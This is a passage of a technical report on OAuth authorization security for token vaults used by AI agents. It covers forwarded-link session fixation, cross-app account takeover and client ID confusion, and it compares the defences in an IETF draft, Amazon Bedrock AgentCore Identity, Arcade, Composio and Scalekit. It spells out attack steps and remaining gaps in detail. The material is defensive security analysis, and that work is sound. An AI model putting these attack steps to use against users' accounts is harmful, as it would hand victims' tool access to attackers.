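While the standard was being drafted, the working group discussed wording for this defence in a thread titled *Auth Code Swap Attack*. The proposed text had the client match the returned value against the browser's "authenticated state", such as a session cookie. The client had to keep that cookie where only the client and the browser could reach it, protected by the same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops one site from reading another's data.

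This check works for an application that runs OAuth on its own site. But the proposed text relied on the login and the redirect address being in one place, which isn't true of a vault or a phone app. The same-origin policy stops a vault from reading the application's cookie, just as it stops an attacker.

The 2012 standard lists the state parameter as recommended, though it also requires clients to protect the redirect address against forged requests. The training company CBT Nuggets wrote in a developer tutorial that the entry should read "strongly recommended". The working group also left the application's own login to the developer. In the thread *Associating access_token with user-agent on client?*, someone asked about matching users to tokens, and a reply said that the session between a browser and a web application was outside the scope of OAuth.

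The security guidance of January 2025 is stricter, but its definition of the threat doesn't fit luring. Lodderstedt and colleagues require clients to prevent CSRF, which they define as requests to the redirect address that come from a malicious third party instead of the provider. When Alice approves Mallory's request, the request to the vault's redirect address comes from the provider, Dropbox, and carries a genuine code from a genuine approval. A developer could therefore follow the rule faithfully and still be open to the attack.

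The guidance also lets a client rely on PKCE instead of the state if the provider supports PKCE. An earlier draft by Lodderstedt explained that the client may then use the state for its original purpose, carrying data about the application. A vault does this when it puts a connection's identifier in the state. PKCE covers forgery as the guidance defines it, so the vault satisfies the rule even though nobody has checked whether the user who returned is the user who asked.

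### The draft's rule that the same user must start and finish

The IETF draft restores the comparison that Eaton proposed in 2009. Würtele and colleagues require the client to ensure that the user who starts an OAuth flow is the user who completes it. They count a vault as a client too, so the requirement also applies to a vault that runs OAuth for an application.

The draft's preferred approach is for the client to identify the user by the existing login and put no session in the link. Where this isn't possible, the client has to compare the session in the link with the login of the user who started the flow. How it does so depends on where that login is visible.

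1. If the redirect address can read the application's session, the client makes the comparison there. This is the simple case of a web application that runs OAuth on its own site.
2. If it can't, the developer can make the session available. One way is to move the redirect address to the site where the user is logged in. Another is to have the user log in to the application again, in the browser that has just come back from the provider.
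3. Alternatively, the client can leave the redirect address where it is and send the browser on to the site or phone app that holds the session. This is the verification redirect. For phone apps, the draft requires the redirect methods in an existing OAuth standard for native apps.

Each option has a drawback. If the application hosts the redirect address, its developer has to do some of the OAuth work that the vault was meant to remove. A second login interrupts honest users, particularly on a phone, where they have already logged in to the app. A verification redirect is almost invisible to the user, but it requires new code in both the application and the vault.

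The comparison must come before the client requests an access token, because no token for Alice's account should exist, even briefly, if the users don't match. A vault therefore has to hold the authorization code while it waits for the application's answer. The recommended ten-minute limit on codes is ample for an automatic redirect but could be tight for a user who has to log in again and has forgotten the password.

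An attacker must also be unable to control where the last redirect goes, for the same reason that Revision A fixed the callback in advance. But the draft has no counterpart to the verifier for this redirect. Suppose a vault keeps Alice's code and sends her browser to the application with only an identifier that Mallory has had since the start. Mallory can open the same address in her own browser, and the application will correctly report that Mallory is logged in. She can then claim the approval, much as she could have in 2009, unless Alice's arrival has already cancelled the request. A vault can prevent this by adding a fresh, unguessable value to the last redirect and requiring the application to return it.

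### Binding the approval to the right tool and tenant

Even when the same user starts and finishes a flow, an attacker's tool can steal the authorization code. This attack is called cross-app account takeover (COAT). Würtele and colleagues rename it "cross-toolkit" and extend it to vaults with many tenants. Their rule gives each configured tool a unique identifier, which the client must check when the browser returns.

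The identifier always includes the tool. It must also include the tenant if two tenants could have tools with the same name, and the provider if one tool can use several providers and an attacker might control one of them. The client builds a separate redirect address from each identifier. It stores the identifier in the user's session when authorization begins, compares it with the one in the address where the authorization code arrives, and stops if they differ.

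Separate addresses alone don't stop COAT. The code can arrive at the Dropbox tool's address while the session still refers to the attacker's tool. A client that checks only the session will then send the code to the attacker's server. Version 03 of the draft adds a warning about this mistake.

A client may instead use an older defence based on each provider's issuer identifier, a name from which the client can look up the provider's addresses. To use it, the client must have dropped an older type of flow that returns tokens through the browser, and it must look up the addresses at run time. Looking them up once to fill in a settings form isn't enough, because someone could later pair an honest provider's name with an attacker's address. The draft's own method also works when a developer types in the addresses by hand, and Luo and colleagues found that every vault they examined set up its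 providers manually.

### Shared consent through a broker

A broker, such as a token vault, is a service that obtains access from providers on behalf of other applications. The remaining rule concerns which application receives the approval. It addresses client ID confusion, in which a malicious application can reuse the approval that Alice gave to an honest one because many applications share a registration.

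Würtele and colleagues give brokers two remedies and require at least one.

| | Separate registrations | Consent page at the broker |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Each application registers at each provider and hands its credentials to the broker | The broker names the application and asks the user before going to the provider |
| Whose name the provider shows | The application's | The broker's |
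| Consent pages in one flow | At most one | Up to two |
| Registrations for 50 applications and 20 providers | Up to 1,000 | 20 |

The last row shows why sharing a registration is convenient for vaults. A broker can keep that convenience if it has its own consent page. It may remember Alice's answer for each application, but it must not apply her answer for one application to another. Neither remedy requires changes at the provider.

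Applications under the same management may share an approval, so a company that runs five internal tools through its own broker doesn't have to ask its staff to approve each one. A vault that serves outside developers has to get a separate approval for each developer's applications.

A consent page at the broker doesn't stop luring. If Mallory uses an honest application, the page shows that application's correct name, and Alice may well agree. It is therefore still necessary to check that the user who approves is the user who asked. That check isn't sufficient either, because the code can go to the wrong tool even when the users match.

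### The draft's status

The IETF working group published its first version of *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security BCP* in December 2025, repeating an earlier individual draft without changes. The next revision clarified how session fixation relates to request forgery and PKCE, and version 02 added the rule on shared consent. Luo and colleagues presented the work at the IETF's 125th meeting. Version 03 dates from July 2026 and expires on January 7, 2027. The draft will update the 2025 security guidance and several older standards, including the one from 2012, if the IETF approves it. Until then, any of its requirements can still change.

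In November 2025, several members of the working group favoured deprecating the state as a defence against request forgery in OAuth 2.1, since PKCE serves that purpose. One member objected that a client generally can't tell whether a provider enforces PKCE. When an application runs OAuth on its own site, a state tied to the login cookie also protects against luring. A developer who drops the state for PKCE loses that protection unless something like the draft's rule replaces it.

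Approval of the draft would also not let providers enforce the rule. In 2009, a photo site could refuse to issue an access token to any client that didn't present a verifier. The comparison between two application users happens at the client, or between the application and its vault. Dropbox can't tell whether anyone has made it, because it receives the same valid code and client secret either way.

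## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: a second check after the user approves

A token vault can enforce user binding, which a provider can't, by refusing to obtain a token until the application reports who is at the browser. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a set of services for building and running agents, now does this in its token vault, AgentCore Identity. Amazon added the check after Luo and colleagues demonstrated the forwarded-link attack against the product.

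### How the vault stored a victim's token under the attacker

AWS's *Securing AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity*, a blog post from October 2025, follows a user who asks an agent to schedule a meeting in Google Calendar. The flow in the post has no second check:

1. The user logs in to the application, whose login service issues a signed token for that user.
2. The agent sends this token to AgentCore Identity, which verifies the signature and the expiry time. It returns a workload access token, a credential that represents this agent acting for this user.
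3. The agent uses the workload access token to request access to Google Calendar. The vault has no Google token for the user, so it returns an authorization link.
4. The user approves the request. Google sends the code to AgentCore Identity, which exchanges it for an access token and stores that token under the agent and the user from step 2.
5. AgentCore Identity sends the browser back to the application.

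Amazon verifies the user in step 2, before the link exists, and doesn't check again. Mallory passes that check because she is logged in as herself.

Luo and colleagues used Dropbox as the tool in their demonstration, and the vault stored the victim's approval under the attacker's user. The application could have recognized the wrong user from its cookie in step 5, but by then the attacker's agent could already use the token.

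### The repaired flow, call by call

In the repaired flow, the browser returns to the application before the vault obtains a token.

1. **Request.** The agent calls `GetResourceOauth2Token`. The call contains the workload access token, the name of the tool's settings, the permissions wanted and the application's return address.
2. **Link.** If the vault already has a usable token, it returns that token. Otherwise it returns an authorization link and a `session_uri`, which identifies the pending authorization. Both expire after ten minutes.
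3. **Approval.** The user opens the link and approves. The provider sends the browser to Amazon's callback with the authorization code.
4. **Verification redirect.** Amazon keeps the code and redirects the browser to the application's return address. It attaches the `session_uri` in a parameter called `session_id`.
5. **Report.** The application reads its own login session from the browser. It then calls `CompleteResourceTokenAuth` with the `session_uri` and the current user's identity.
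6. **Release.** If this is the user from step 1, Amazon exchanges the code and stores the token. The agent repeats its first call and receives the token.

In AWS's May 2026 walkthrough, *Secure AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity on Amazon ECS*, the code exchange comes after the application's report. This order satisfies the IETF draft, which requires the comparison to come before the token request.

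If Alice opens Mallory's link, her browser reaches step 5 with her own cookie, so the application reports Alice, but the vault has Mallory on record for the request. If Alice has no account, her browser sends no cookie and the application has no user to report. Amazon doesn't request a token in either case.

The check also stops login CSRF. If Mallory approves access to her own Dropbox and sends Alice the resulting return address, the application again reports Alice as the user for a request that Mallory started.

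AWS's developer guide, *OAuth 2.0 authorization URL session binding*, says the application should check that the current user is the one who began the flow. If the users differ, the application should do nothing or log the attempt. But the guide's sample code only reports the current user and leaves the comparison to Amazon. This works because the *CompleteResourceTokenAuth* call accepts only the identity that began the flow, according to its AWS reference page.

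The application must take the user's identity from the browser that has just arrived, and AWS warns developers not to take it from a remote session cache. Suppose the application records on its server that this `session_uri` belongs to Mallory. When Alice's browser arrives, the application looks up the `session_uri` and reports Mallory as the user. Amazon expects Mallory, so the check passes, even though the application never checked Alice's cookie. The original attack therefore still works, even if the application makes every call in the right order.

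### Callback URL and session-binding URL

The repaired flow has two return addresses, which AWS notes that developers often confuse.

| | Callback URL | Session-binding URL |
|---|---|---|
| Who hosts the page | Amazon | The application's developer |
| Where the developer registers it | At the provider, such as GitHub | At AgentCore Identity |
| What the browser brings | The authorization code and the state | The `session_id` |
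| What the page is for | Receiving the code | Finding out which application user is at the browser |

Amazon's names for the session-binding URL add to the confusion. It is `resourceOauth2ReturnUrl` in the first API call and `callback_url` in Amazon's Python library, and the developer guide's example address for it ends in "/callback".

A developer who swaps the two addresses will usually notice, because a provider that checks redirect addresses will reject the request. The developer is less likely to notice that the session-binding page only displays "authorization complete", or that it completes the request without reading the login session.

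### Signed token or plain identifier

User binding also depends on the application correctly identifying its user when it starts the request and again when it completes it. AgentCore Identity accepts a signed user token or a plain identifier.

The signed token is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a set of statements about a user, signed by the login service that issued it. Amazon checks the issuer, the signature and the expiry time. It then combines the issuer's name with the user's identifier at that issuer, so it can distinguish two users who have the same identifier at different login services. A valid token proves that the login service issued it for this user, but a thief can use a stolen token until it expires, so it doesn't prove that the user is present.

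A plain identifier is a string the application chooses, such as "alice". Amazon doesn't verify it, so it proves only that a program with the necessary AWS permission supplied it. AWS's *Authenticate and authorize with Inbound Auth and Outbound Auth* describes two uses for it, by companies that maintain their own user identifiers and by developers who want to test before they have a login service. For production systems with a login service, AWS recommends the signed token.

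The plain identifier is dangerous when it comes from the user's own device. On Amazon's hosting service for agents, the identifier arrives in a request header. Suppose Mallory logs in as herself but sends a header that names Alice, and the application passes it on. The agent then receives a workload access token for Alice, and with it any tool tokens Alice has already approved. Mallory doesn't need to send Alice a link, and session binding can't stop her because there is no new approval.

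AWS therefore tells developers to derive the identifier from the authenticated login. The permission to supply the identifier is separate from the permission to run the agent, and only trusted programs should have it. AWS also recommends logging each identifier with the program that sent it, and blocking the permission to supply identifiers wherever an agent doesn't need it.

A plain identifier can be safe if the application verifies the user first. The May 2026 walkthrough uses one because a single token can't satisfy both Amazon's load balancer and AgentCore. The load balancer, which receives the application's web traffic, logs users in through Microsoft's Entra ID and needs a token intended for Microsoft's user-information service to finish the login. AgentCore needs a token intended for the application. The application therefore checks a separate token signed by the load balancer, extracts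 the user's identifier and sends only that to AgentCore. This makes the application's developer responsible for the verification.

A signed token can also identify the wrong party. Jinno (2026), in *I Tried Connecting GitHub, Slack, and Google Calendar to an AI Agent*, describes a system in which the agent passes on each user's token when it requests a tool. Jinno explains that if the agent used its own token, the vault would store every user's access under a single identity. Alice and Mallory would then share an identity in the vault, so a comparison between them would always succeed.

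### Why the return address must match exactly

The verification redirect sends the browser to one more address, which an attacker may try to change. A page that forwards visitors to an address the attacker chooses is called an open redirect. A partial check of the address can fail, as in Luo and colleagues' two Microsoft cases, where the last redirect took the code to a page that leaked it.

In Luo and colleagues' Power Apps case, the correct page and the community page with the attacker's script were on different subdomains of the product's site. The researchers used this leak to read a victim's Outlook email.

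In the Azure case, the address included the redirect page's version number, so the attacker only had to change that number to reach the older, leaky page.

Both destinations were on Microsoft's domains, so a rule that accepts any page on a trusted site would have allowed them. An exact comparison rejects the first because the subdomain and path differ, and the second because the version number differs.

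AgentCore accepts only a return address that the developer has registered for the agent, according to AWS's *GetResourceOauth2Token*. The agent supplies the address in its call to Amazon, so Mallory can't change it by editing the link. Registration adds protection if an application carelessly lets its users choose the address. But an exact match doesn't help if the registered page forwards the browser elsewhere or runs an attacker's script.

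### What the last redirect should carry

In the Microsoft cases, the last redirect carried the authorization code, which is why a wrong address was so damaging. Luo and colleagues' 2025 talk describes two ways to build a verification redirect. In one, the vault forwards the code and the state to the application, which sends them back with the user's identity. In the other, the vault keeps the code and attaches a nonce, a random value used only once. Either way, the browser returning from the provider carries a value Mallory didn't have when she started the request.

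AgentCore keeps the code but attaches the `session_uri`, which is also part of the original authorization link. Mallory therefore knows the `session_uri` from the start and could use it in her own browser to claim Alice's approval once Alice has given it.

The attack would fail if Alice's arrival had already cancelled the request. But the application makes no call that could cancel it if Alice has no account there, or if the application does nothing when the users differ. Mallory would then have until the link expires to complete the attack. The documented steps don't rule this out, although Amazon may have a safeguard that it doesn't describe.

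An application may be able to close this gap with `customState`, an optional string that it includes in its first call and that Amazon returns to the session-binding URL. The string would have to be random, and the application would have to keep it on its own server and require it when the browser returns. Mallory then couldn't imitate Alice's return unless the string appeared somewhere Mallory could see before Alice approved, such as in Mallory's cookie. AWS strongly recommends `customState`, but for protection against forged requests, and a common way to provide that protection is to keep a copy of the string in a cookie.

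### A code delivered to another tenant's tool

Luo and colleagues' second demonstration against AgentCore used cross-app account takeover (COAT) between two tenants. At the time, all tenants and tools shared one callback URL at Amazon. Suppose the approval page for a tool owned by Mallory, the malicious tenant, redirects Alice's browser to Dropbox in the name of an honest application. Amazon then sends the resulting authorization code to Mallory's server because the state points to her tool.

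Mallory can't exchange the code herself because she doesn't have the honest application's client secret. Würtele and colleagues describe how an attacker gets around this by injecting the code into a new connection. Mallory asks the honest application for Dropbox access under her own account, then opens Amazon's callback with Alice's code and the state from her own request. Amazon, which has the client secret, then exchanges the code for her.

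PKCE doesn't reliably prevent the injection. Mallory can first start her request at the honest application, then redirect Alice's browser to the resulting Dropbox link, changing only the state. Dropbox then ties Alice's code to the challenge from Mallory's request, and Amazon holds the matching verifier. The session binding check also passes, because Mallory both starts the request and returns to the application.

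Amazon fixed the flaw by adding a random identifier to the callback URL of each tool's settings and checking it when the code arrives. Mallory now has two choices of callback URL when she redirects Alice's browser to Dropbox. If she gives the honest application's URL, the code arrives there with a state that belongs to her own tool, and Amazon stops the authorization. If she gives her own tool's URL, Dropbox refuses the request because the honest application never registered that URL.

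The unique callback URLs slightly complicate setup. A provider asks for the callback URL before it issues a client ID and secret, but AWS creates the URL only once the tool's settings exist. AWS tells developers to create the settings with placeholder credentials, register the URL with the provider and then enter the real credentials. Jinno found that a GitHub OAuth app accepts only one callback URL, so the test and production versions of an application need separate registrations.

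### What the developer has to host

During local development, AgentCore's starter toolkit hosts the session-binding page and calls `CompleteResourceTokenAuth` automatically. In production, the developer must host a public page, register its address, read the user's login session and make the API call.

A successful local test is therefore weak evidence that the production check works. The developer is usually the only user, so the same person starts and finishes each request. A developer can test the check better by starting a request from one account, approving it from a second account in another browser, and confirming that neither account receives the token.

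In Jinno's system, the application saves a pending record under the user's identifier and a hash of the `session_uri` before it shows the user a link. When a browser returns, the application looks for a pending record under the user who is now logged in. Alice has no such record for Mallory's request, so the application rejects her return before it contacts Amazon. Each record can complete only once and expires after 15 minutes. The hash keeps anyone who reads the database from learning a usable `session_uri`.

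When Jinno built the system, Amazon offered no notification that an approval was complete, so the agent retries its tool call every five seconds and gives up after five minutes. A user who takes seven minutes can still approve access through the link, but then has to ask the agent again.

Jinno's return page completes the request as soon as it loads. Jinno suggests a confirmation button for production, which would help against interception. If Mallory obtains Alice's link, she can approve the request with her own GitHub account, stop before the application's return page loads and send Alice that page's address. Alice started the request and is logged in, so opening the page would connect her user to Mallory's GitHub account. A button would give Alice a chance to refuse, particularly if the page names the GitHub account.

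Some agents have no web page for a browser to return to. A coding assistant inside a programmer's editor, for example, may be unable to show an authorization link or check the user afterwards. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now offers a managed consent portal* (2026) describes a hosted page that Amazon introduced for such clients on September 1, 2026, where users can connect tools and see which ones they have already connected.

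Each portal serves one AgentCore Gateway, the service through which agents reach their tools. Users log in through the same login service that the gateway trusts, as AWS's *Configure a consent portal* explains, and the browser never receives an access token. Amazon can therefore identify the user directly instead of relying on the application to do so. An administrator can send the portal's address to a whole team, because each person logs in separately and the address isn't tied to anyone's pending request.

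If a team connects its tools in the portal before work begins, users approve access they may never need, which just-in-time consent is meant to avoid. The portal also requires a gateway that accepts signed user tokens, so an application that identifies users only by plain IDs still has to host its own session-binding page.

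## Arcade, Composio and Scalekit: user verification as a product setting

Amazon's second check works only if the application's developer builds a page for it. Arcade, Composio and Scalekit, three smaller companies that run token vaults, ask developers for a similar page. If the developer doesn't build one, Arcade prevents members of the public from connecting their accounts, while Composio and Scalekit let them connect without anyone checking who approved.

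### Arcade's two verifiers

Luo and colleagues told Arcade about the forwarded-link attack in April 2025. In July, a few weeks before their Black Hat talk, Arcade released version 2.0.0 of its Engine, the server software behind its authorization flows. Arcade's *Changelog* (2025) calls the old practice of skipping user verification insecure. Developers who run the Engine on their own servers can't skip verification after they upgrade.

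By default, Arcade now has each user sign in to an Arcade account during authorization. If the browser already has an Arcade session, this happens without a prompt. Arcade can read that session itself, so the developer writes no code. But according to Arcade's *Secure and Brand the Auth Flow in Production*, every user then needs an Arcade account that belongs to the developer's project. That suits a small team or a developer testing alone, but not an application with thousands of customers.

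For a public application, the developer builds a custom verifier, which is Arcade's form of the verification redirect:

1. The application asks Arcade for access to a tool and supplies its user's identifier.
2. The user opens the link and approves at the provider.
3. Arcade redirects the browser to the verifier route, a page on the application's site. The developer has entered its address in Arcade's dashboard beforehand. The redirect carries a `flow_id`, which identifies the pending authorization.
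4. The application reads the current user's identifier from its own session and sends it to Arcade with the `flow_id`, in a call named `confirm_user`. The call includes the application's API key, so it has to come from a server and not from the browser.
5. If the identifier matches the one from step 1, Arcade confirms the user, and the application can wait for the authorization to complete. If it doesn't, Arcade returns an error with the code `user_mismatch`.

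The separate error code is useful because a mismatch can be innocent. Alice may have two accounts in the application and have opened the link while logged in to the wrong one. The code lets the application send her to its login page instead of showing a general failure message.

Arcade offers default OAuth apps, which are its own registrations with providers, so that developers can start without registering themselves. Any approval through one of these apps requires the user to sign in to Arcade and be a member of the project, even if the developer has built a custom verifier. This limits client ID confusion, in which a malicious application reuses the approval that a user gave to an honest one. If a malicious developer sends Alice a link from their own project, her approval can't complete because she isn't a member of that project. The membership requirement isn't one of the two remedies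 that the IETF draft lists for shared registrations, and it would fail if the malicious developer first persuaded Alice to join the project.

### An attack under another attack's name

Arcade described the flaw publicly in January 2026. *How Arcade Proactively Addressed The First Major Identity Vulnerability in Agentic AI* (Barbettini, 2026) describes Mallory's forwarded link but calls the attack COAT instead of cross-user session fixation. The researchers use COAT for an attack in which a malicious tool steals an authorization code.

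The mix-up matters because the two attacks need different defences. A developer who looks up COAT will learn to give every tool its own redirect address, which does not protect against a forwarded link.

In a later post, Arcade.dev uses the two names correctly but says that checking the user stops both attacks. That check alone doesn't stop COAT. The fix also requires unique redirect addresses, which the January post mentions.

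### The alternatives Arcade rejected

Before settling on user verification, Arcade discussed several other defences with the researchers. It rejected PKCE because PKCE protects a request without checking who made it. Barbettini gives reasons for rejecting five more and calls everything except session binding "security theater". Barbettini's conclusion is right for the forwarded-link attack, but some of the reasons are incomplete, and a few of the rejected measures help against other attacks.

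The first of the five is a cryptographic signature on the initial request. Barbettini objects that the attacker generates and signs that request, so the signature only validates the attacker's input. Strictly, Mallory wouldn't hold the signing key, but the application or the vault would sign for her because she is a real user making a permitted request.

The objection holds anyway, because the signature is made before anyone opens the link. It can cover the pending authorization *f*, the user who asks, *U*, and the name of the tool, but not *C*, the person whose browser returns. When Alice opens Mallory's link, the signature is valid and confirms that Mallory asked for Dropbox, but it proves nothing about Alice.

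A cryptographic binding therefore has to cover both ends of the flow. The vault needs a second statement, made after the approval, that links *f* to *C*, and it must then compare *C* with *U*. This statement must come from a party that can see the application's login session. Arcade's `confirm_user` call is such a statement, and it uses the API key instead of a signature to prove that the application made it. Signing the call as well would make it harder to forge, but the result of the comparison would still depend on how the application identified *C*.

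Arcade also considered comparing the application user with the account name that the provider returns. Barbettini points out that some providers return no name and others use different formats, such as a username at GitHub and an email address at Gmail. An application could get around the formats by asking each user to enter their GitHub name in advance. But Mallory could enter Alice's, and the comparison would then succeed when Alice approved Mallory's request. To prevent this, the application would have to verify each name first by having the user log in at GitHub and tying that login to the right application user, which is the same problem the comparison was meant to solve.

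The comparison can work inside a company that issues both accounts through one login service, since the company already knows which GitHub account belongs to which employee. A product open to the public can't use it to decide who may connect, but the account name is still worth showing to the user.

Barbettini argues that short time limits fail because an attacker in a live chat can get a victim to click quickly, and a limit short enough to prevent this would make the application unusable. Mallory also controls when the clock starts, because it starts when she requests the link. She can wait until Alice is answering her messages, and request a new link whenever one expires. With silent approval, the attack then takes a few seconds. An honest user who has to find a password and read a consent page needs longer, so a tight limit would lock out honest users first. Time limits do help against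 someone who finds an old link in a log.

Hiding the link in a pop-up window or an embedded frame doesn't work because Mallory can read any address her own browser loads. A pop-up could support a real check if the application's logged-in page stayed open behind it and the vault waited for that page to confirm, because Alice would have no such page open when she followed a forwarded link. But that would be another form of session binding, and sending the result to the wrong window could leak the code, as it did in Azure's portal.

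The last alternative is a separate OAuth registration for each project. Barbettini accepts that this helps when the attacker and the victim use different applications, but it does nothing when they use the same one, because both requests then carry the same client ID. That account is fair, but it describes a partial defence, so "theater" is the wrong word. Arcade itself tells developers of public applications to supply their own registration along with a custom verifier.

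### Composio's optional check

Composio calls its version callback identity verification. Composio's *Connected Accounts* describes the forwarded-link attack accurately and calls it OAuth session fixation. The check is off until the developer enters a verifier address in the project's settings. It then applies to every connection in the project that sends the user through a provider's approval page.

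After the approval, Composio redirects the browser to the verifier address with a single value, the `session_uri`, and no user identifier, connection identifier or tool name. Composio explains in *OAuth callback identity verification* that this is deliberate, because the application is supposed to identify the user from its own login session. A developer therefore can't take the shortcut of copying a user identifier from the address.

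The application's server then sends the `session_uri` and the user's identifier to Composio. According to Composio's *Complete a deferred OAuth connection after identity verification*, Composio checks that the calling project owns the pending connection, so another customer's API key can't complete it. It then compares the user with the connection's owner and exchanges the code for a token only if they match. The IETF draft requires this order.

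If the user is the wrong one, Composio marks the connection as failed, and the `session_uri` no longer works for anyone. Other errors leave the connection pending, but the application has to start again, because each `session_uri` works once and lasts ten minutes.

Composio also refuses to start a connection for the user named `default` while the check is on. Developers can use `default` as a placeholder when they don't distinguish between users. If every request belonged to `default` and the application reported `default` at the end, the comparison would succeed for both Mallory and Alice.

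Turning the check on in a working product takes some planning. The verifier address has to be public and use HTTPS, so a developer testing on a laptop needs a tunnel to make it reachable from the internet. Composio stops using the return address the application set for each connection, so the verifier page has to send the user onward itself. Connections a developer starts from Composio's dashboard can't complete, because they belong to a dashboard user the application has no record of.

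The check also doesn't apply to connections made before the change, so if Mallory had already gained access to Alice's Dropbox, she would keep it. A developer who suspects this can use Composio's API to revoke the older connections and ask users to approve again.

### Scalekit's three modes

Scalekit announced its check in April 2026. A connection becomes active only when the user has consented at the provider and the application has confirmed that the same user is logged in, according to Scalekit's *User verification* (2026). That describes the strictest setting. Scalekit's *Verify users* lists three:

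- **Custom user verifier.** The application confirms the user, as at Arcade and Composio. Scalekit recommends this for production.
- **Scalekit users only.** Scalekit checks that the person approving has an invitation to the developer's workspace and is signed in to its dashboard. This is meant for testing within a team.
- **None.** The connection activates as soon as the provider's approval is complete, whoever gave it.

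New environments start with None. An earlier version of the guide, Scalekit's *Verify user identity*, listed only the other two modes.

With the custom verifier, the application requests a link by sending the user's identifier, the address of its verification page, and preferably a random `state`. This `state` travels between Scalekit and the application, and is separate from the one the vault sends to Dropbox. The application keeps a copy in a cookie in the browser that started the request. When a browser arrives at the verification page, the application first compares the returned `state` with the cookie. It then reads the user's identifier from its session and sends it to Scalekit with an `auth_request_id`, which identifies the pending authorization.

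The user comparison checks that the same user started and finished the consent flow, and the cookie adds a check that the same browser was used. This second check can reject honest users. Scalekit's diagram includes email as a way to deliver the link, and if Alice asks for a file on her laptop but opens the email on her phone, the phone doesn't have the cookie. An agent that produces a link in the middle of a chat may also have no convenient moment to set the cookie.

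Scalekit's earlier guide allowed an email address as the identifier, but Scalekit now advises against it. Users change their addresses, and a company may give an old address to someone else, who would then match the previous owner's record. Arcade still gives an email address as an example of a suitable identifier.

Scalekit also differs from Composio in when it obtains the token. In its published sequence, Scalekit exchanges the code, stores the tokens as "pending verification", and only then sends the browser to the application. This order doesn't meet the IETF draft's requirement. It appears to be unchanged, since the current guide describes a configuration error in which Scalekit completes the exchange and then has no page to redirect the user to.

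Because Scalekit exchanges the code early, the code can't expire while Alice logs in to the application again. But when Alice approves Mallory's request, Scalekit then holds a working token for Alice's Dropbox that should not exist. Mallory can't use the token while the connection is inactive, so the protection depends on Scalekit enforcing that status everywhere and deleting the token afterwards. Neither guide explains when Scalekit deletes tokens from failed attempts.

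### Who does the work, and what happens if nobody does

| | Arcade | Composio | Scalekit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Sign-in to an Arcade account | No check | No check |
| Check available without writing code | Yes, for project members | No | Yes, for workspace members |
| Where the developer sets the verifier address | Dashboard | Dashboard | In each request for a link |
| What the last redirect carries | `flow_id` | `session_uri` | `auth_request_id` and `state` |
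| When the vault exchanges the code | Not specified in its guide | After the match | Before the match |

In production, all three companies leave the main work to the application's developer. It takes only one public page, one lookup of the current user and one call to the vault. If the developer skips it and keeps Arcade's default, the first customer without an Arcade account can't connect a tool, and the developer has to find out why. With the Composio and Scalekit defaults, every honest user still connects successfully, so nothing prompts the developer to look for the setting.

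Scalekit's stated reason for its default is that an agent may run somewhere that can't confirm who is signed in. This is a real obstacle for agents inside messaging apps, but the default also applies to ordinary web applications that could easily confirm their users. Scalekit could instead require each developer to choose a mode before the first connection activates, and those who need None could still choose it.

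Where the verifier address is set (see the table) also affects safety. At Arcade and Composio it is a fixed setting, so an individual request can't redirect the browser elsewhere. At Scalekit the application sends the address each time. This is safe if the server always supplies the same address, but an application that lets the browser choose it could allow the kind of redirect that leaked codes at Microsoft.

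### Harder cases for the session check

The documented check stops the simple attack in all three products. The cases below are inferred from the published steps, not taken from reports of attacks on these companies. The table shows whether each attack gets past the comparison of users, which all three offer, and the comparison of browsers, which Scalekit recommends adding. "Passes" means the attack gets through.

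| Case | Same user? | Same browser? |
|---|---|---|
| Mallory forwards her link to Alice | Stopped | Stopped |
| Alice's browser is logged in to Mallory's application account | Passes | Stopped |
| The application takes the user's identifier from the browser's request | Passes | Stopped |
| Mallory approves Alice's request, then sends Alice the verification address | Passes | Passes |
| Mallory claims an approval that Alice has finished | Passes | Passes |

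**Alice's browser is logged in as Mallory.** This can happen on a shared computer, or if the application's login page lets an attacker log a visitor in to the attacker's account. Alice opens Mallory's link and approves access to her own Dropbox. The application reports the session's user, Mallory, so the vault finds a match. Scalekit's cookie stops this version of the attack because Mallory started the request in a different browser.

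The cookie doesn't help if Alice is in Mallory's account without noticing and asks the agent for a file from her own Dropbox. The same user and browser start and finish the request, and her Dropbox token ends up in Mallory's account. The application can reduce the risk by protecting its login page against forged requests and by showing the name of the current account before it connects a tool. None of the three companies covers this case in its guide to verification.

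**The application trusts an identifier from the browser.** Suppose a developer adds the user's identifier to the verification address when requesting the link, and reads it back when the browser returns. Alice's browser then arrives with Mallory's identifier, and the application reports to the vault that the user is Mallory. The call comes from the right server with a valid API key, so the vault can't detect the error. Arcade's rule that the call must come from a server protects the key but doesn't ensure that the identifier is correct.

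The guides address this mistake with varying emphasis. Scalekit tells developers never to trust values in the URL for identity. Composio keeps identifiers out of its redirect and requires the application to use its own authenticated session. Arcade writes that the identifier typically comes from a session cookie "or other secure storage", which leaves more to the developer's judgement.

**Mallory approves first and sends Alice the last address.** This is the interception attack for which Jinno suggested a confirmation button. Mallory needs the link from a request that Alice started, so the application correctly reports Alice as the user, and her browser has the right `state` cookie.

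Scalekit presents the cookie as protection against attackers who send users crafted verification addresses. The cookie does protect users when the request began in another browser, but here it began in Alice's. Nothing checks whether the browser used for the Dropbox approval is the same one that reached the application.

Two measures that Arcade rejected as defences against luring are useful here. A short time limit gives Mallory less time to approve and reach Alice, and Composio's ten-minute, single-use limit partly does this. It helps more if the verification page shows Alice the provider's account name and asks her to confirm it. However, none of the documented redirects includes that name, and Arcade's and Scalekit's sample code confirms the user as soon as the page loads, without asking her.

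**Mallory claims Alice's finished approval.** If Alice has no account at the application, her approval can stay pending, as at Amazon. Mallory can then claim it if she knows the identifier in the last redirect. Scalekit's cookie doesn't prevent this, because the cookie is in Mallory's browser.

The outcome depends on whether the identifier existed before Alice approved. Composio says it hands over its `session_uri` on the last redirect, so Mallory would normally be unable to see it. Arcade and Scalekit don't specify in their guides whether the `flow_id` or the `auth_request_id` is visible earlier. A developer can't tell from the application's side and would have to ask the vendor, or start a test request and check the original link for the value.

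These cases all involve OAuth, but some tools instead use an API key, which the user copies from the tool's settings and pastes into a form. Scalekit doesn't verify the user for these connections because the user provides the credential directly, and Composio's check covers only connections with a provider redirect. But if anyone with the link can open the form, Mallory could forward that link to Alice too, and Alice's key would go into Mallory's connection. Fewer people would fall for this, because they would have to find and paste a key instead of clicking once. An application can prevent it by showing the form only to the logged-in user who asked for the connection.

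## The Model Context Protocol: sending the user to a web page for approval

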